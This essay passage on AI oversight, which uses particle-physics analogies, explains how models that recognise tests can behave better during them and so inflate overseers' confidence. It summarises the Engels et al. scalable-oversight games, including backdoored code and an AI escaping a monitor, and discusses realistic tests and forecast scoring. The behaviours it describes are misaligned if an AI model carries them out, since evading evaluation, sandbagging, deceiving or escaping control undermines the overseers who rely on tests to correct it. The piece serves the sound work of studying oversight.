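Even where people can measure something about an AI model, the measurement may not hold outside the test. Models increasingly show signs of recognising when they are being tested, and developers now discuss this in system cards, the reports they publish alongside new models. Agents have also tried to find out how they were being graded.

A model that recognises tests can respond differently during them, and the difference can be large. Detectors also change, as CMS found when radiation slowly altered its crystals, but a crystal does not respond differently during a calibration run.

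Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the tasks it classifies as real use and in none of those it classifies as tests. It classifies 95% of tests correctly. In 3,000 tests, it mistakes 150 for real use and misbehaves in about three of them. The overseer measures a misbehaviour rate of 0.1%, a twentieth of the rate in real use. If the model classified every test correctly, the overseer would see no misbehaviour and calculate an upper limit of 0.1% at 95% confidence, although the rate in real use would still be 2%.

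If the AI recognises tests as tests, running more of them gives the overseer more unwarranted confidence. When the AI misbehaves in none of 30,000 such tests, the calculated upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour falls to 1 in 10,000, but the real rate stays the same. The calculation assumes that test cases and real cases are exchangeable, which is false when the AI can tell them apart.

If the overseer knew which 150 tests the model mistook for real use, they could calculate the misbehaviour rate from those tests alone. Three cases in 150 gives the correct rate of 2%, though with a wide uncertainty. The overseer can look for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning, but the model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Asking the model afterwards is also unreliable, because its answer may be false.

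Training may have taught the model to be careful in situations that look like tests, because that is where people corrected it. The test results are then just as misleading as if the model were plotting against its overseers. A test that the model recognises can still show that it is able to behave well, but not how often it does.

How much it matters that a model recognizes a test also depends on what the test is for. If the model is trying its best to solve a problem, its score is still informative even if it knows it is being tested. Recognition most undermines tests of how a model behaves when it thinks nobody is watching, or of whether it is hiding an ability.

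### Weaker overseers and stronger systems

An AI system that works against its overseer may get better at doing so as it becomes more capable. Building a better detector does not make collisions harder to measure, so particle physics offers no guide to whether oversight will keep working as AI systems become more capable.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this with four games. In each, a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting past it:

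- In Mafia, a group of villagers has to work out which player is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, the judge is the Guard and the two debaters are the Houdinis.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another inspects the code.
- In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model decides what happens.

They gave each model an Elo rating, as in chess, for each role. If the Houdini's rating is H and the Guard's is G, the probability that the Guard wins is

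1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A Guard rated 400 points lower than its opponent wins about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers.

They used the results to study a plan in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. If a single step fails, the whole plan fails. Suppose greater general ability improves both players' ratings at the same rate, and the Guard has an advantage of A points over a Houdini of equal ability. If the total gap is D points, divided into n equal steps, the probability of success is

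[1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))]ⁿ.

With D = 400 and A = 400, oversight succeeds 50% of the time in one step, 58% in two and 56% in three. Each smaller step is more likely to succeed, but all of them must succeed. If the Guard has no advantage (A = 0), the success rate falls from 9% with one step to 6% with two. Training a chain of overseers therefore helps only if the task already favours the overseer.

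Engels and colleagues calculated the best result for each game when the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability:

| Game | Probability that oversight succeeds | What happens as models become more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% | Both sides improve, the Guard faster |
| Debate | 51.7% | The judge improves and the debaters' results stay about the same |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Both sides improve, the Houdini faster |
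| Wargames | 9.4% | The Guard improves and the Houdini's results stay about the same |

A judge in Debate who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, so its figure is less impressive than its lead over the others suggests. Engels and colleagues expect success rates in all four games to be lower with still stronger systems. They compare their aim with safety standards in other industries, such as the US requirement that the chance of damage to a nuclear reactor's core be below 1 in 10,000 a year.

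These percentages are not forecasts for real systems. They assume that the trends continue beyond the models tested and that neither side reaches a point where more ability stops helping. The tested models included GPT-4o and are now far behind the best. The percentages also treat the steps as independent, but dependence between them could make the true figure higher or lower. The researchers told the models to deceive, and a model that had learned to deceive in training might be better at it.

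Some results are less discouraging. In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis produced working flaws more often, but these were no harder to detect than those from less capable ones. In Debate, more capable judges performed better regardless of the debaters' ability. Overseers may therefore gain a lot by choosing tasks that favour them, whereas physicists cannot choose how nature behaves.

The plan also has to work for each new generation of AI. If each generation has a 10% chance of escaping oversight, the chance of getting through seven generations without a failure is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. If the risk is 1% per generation, that chance falls to about 50% after 69 generations. A physicist who makes a false claim can withdraw it and take more data, but this calculation assumes that the first failure is permanent.

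### Tests that look like real use

An obvious response is to make tests that models cannot recognise. If a model could not tell tests from real use at all, it could not behave differently in the two.

There is an exact limit on how much difference a small clue can make. Suppose an overseer mixes test cases and real ones in equal numbers, and the best possible guesser identifies them correctly with probability g. For any fixed model that sees only these cases, the misbehaviour rates in tests and in real use can differ by at most

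2g − 1.

If the best guesser is right 52% of the time, the rates of misbehavior in tests and in real cases can differ by at most 4 percentage points. That limit would be good enough for many purposes, but it would not rule out rare disasters, because a model that never misbehaved in the tests could still misbehave in up to 4% of real cases. Lowering the limit to one in a million would require the best guesser to be right no more than 50.00005% of the time, and an overseer would need around a trillion cases to measure such a small difference from 50%.

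The overseer also has to find the best guesser. If a person or a weaker model fails to tell the test from real use when the system being tested can, the measured value of g will be too low, and so will the limit. This is one way overseeing a superhuman system may be harder than testing today's models.

The simplest way to make a test realistic is to use real cases. An overseer can examine decisions the system has already made, as physicists do with zero-bias events, or give the system old tasks again. Neither method provides many rare and dangerous situations. No responsible company would give a model a real chance to cause a catastrophe just to see what it does, so tests of such situations have to be artificial. LIGO did not have this difficulty when it tested its own physicists, because a planted signal put nobody in danger.

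Keeping the true values on a computer that an agent cannot reach, as in HEP-Ex-Bench, prevents the agent from copying them. This works even if the agent knows that it is being tested, as long as it is trying to do well, but it does not stop an agent from deliberately doing badly. But in a test of whether a model will follow the rules when nobody seems to be watching, the model usually knows the right answer already, so the overseer has to hide the fact that someone is watching.

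Predictions about future events are safer still in one respect, because nobody has the answers yet. An overseer can record a model's forecasts and score them once the outcomes are known. If the scoring rule is strictly proper, the model will do best on average by giving its honest probabilities, even if it has the full details of the rule. To avoid a long wait, the overseer can ask about experiments that researchers have finished but not published or, if the model has no internet access, experiments published after its training data ended.

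Forecasts can give an overseer a null hypothesis for some questions that seem to depend on judgement. If an AI system argues that one research direction is better than another, the overseer can ask it which experiments will succeed in the next six months and check whether its forecasts are more accurate than a simple guess. Good forecasts are evidence that the system understands the subject, but weaker evidence that its ten-year strategy is right, since a system can predict the next experiment well and still be wrong about where the field should go.

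An agent that can act in the world may be able to make its own predictions come true, so it should not forecast events it can influence. The forecasts that matter most for safety are about what a system will do once people depend on it, so people can score them only after they have started to depend on it.
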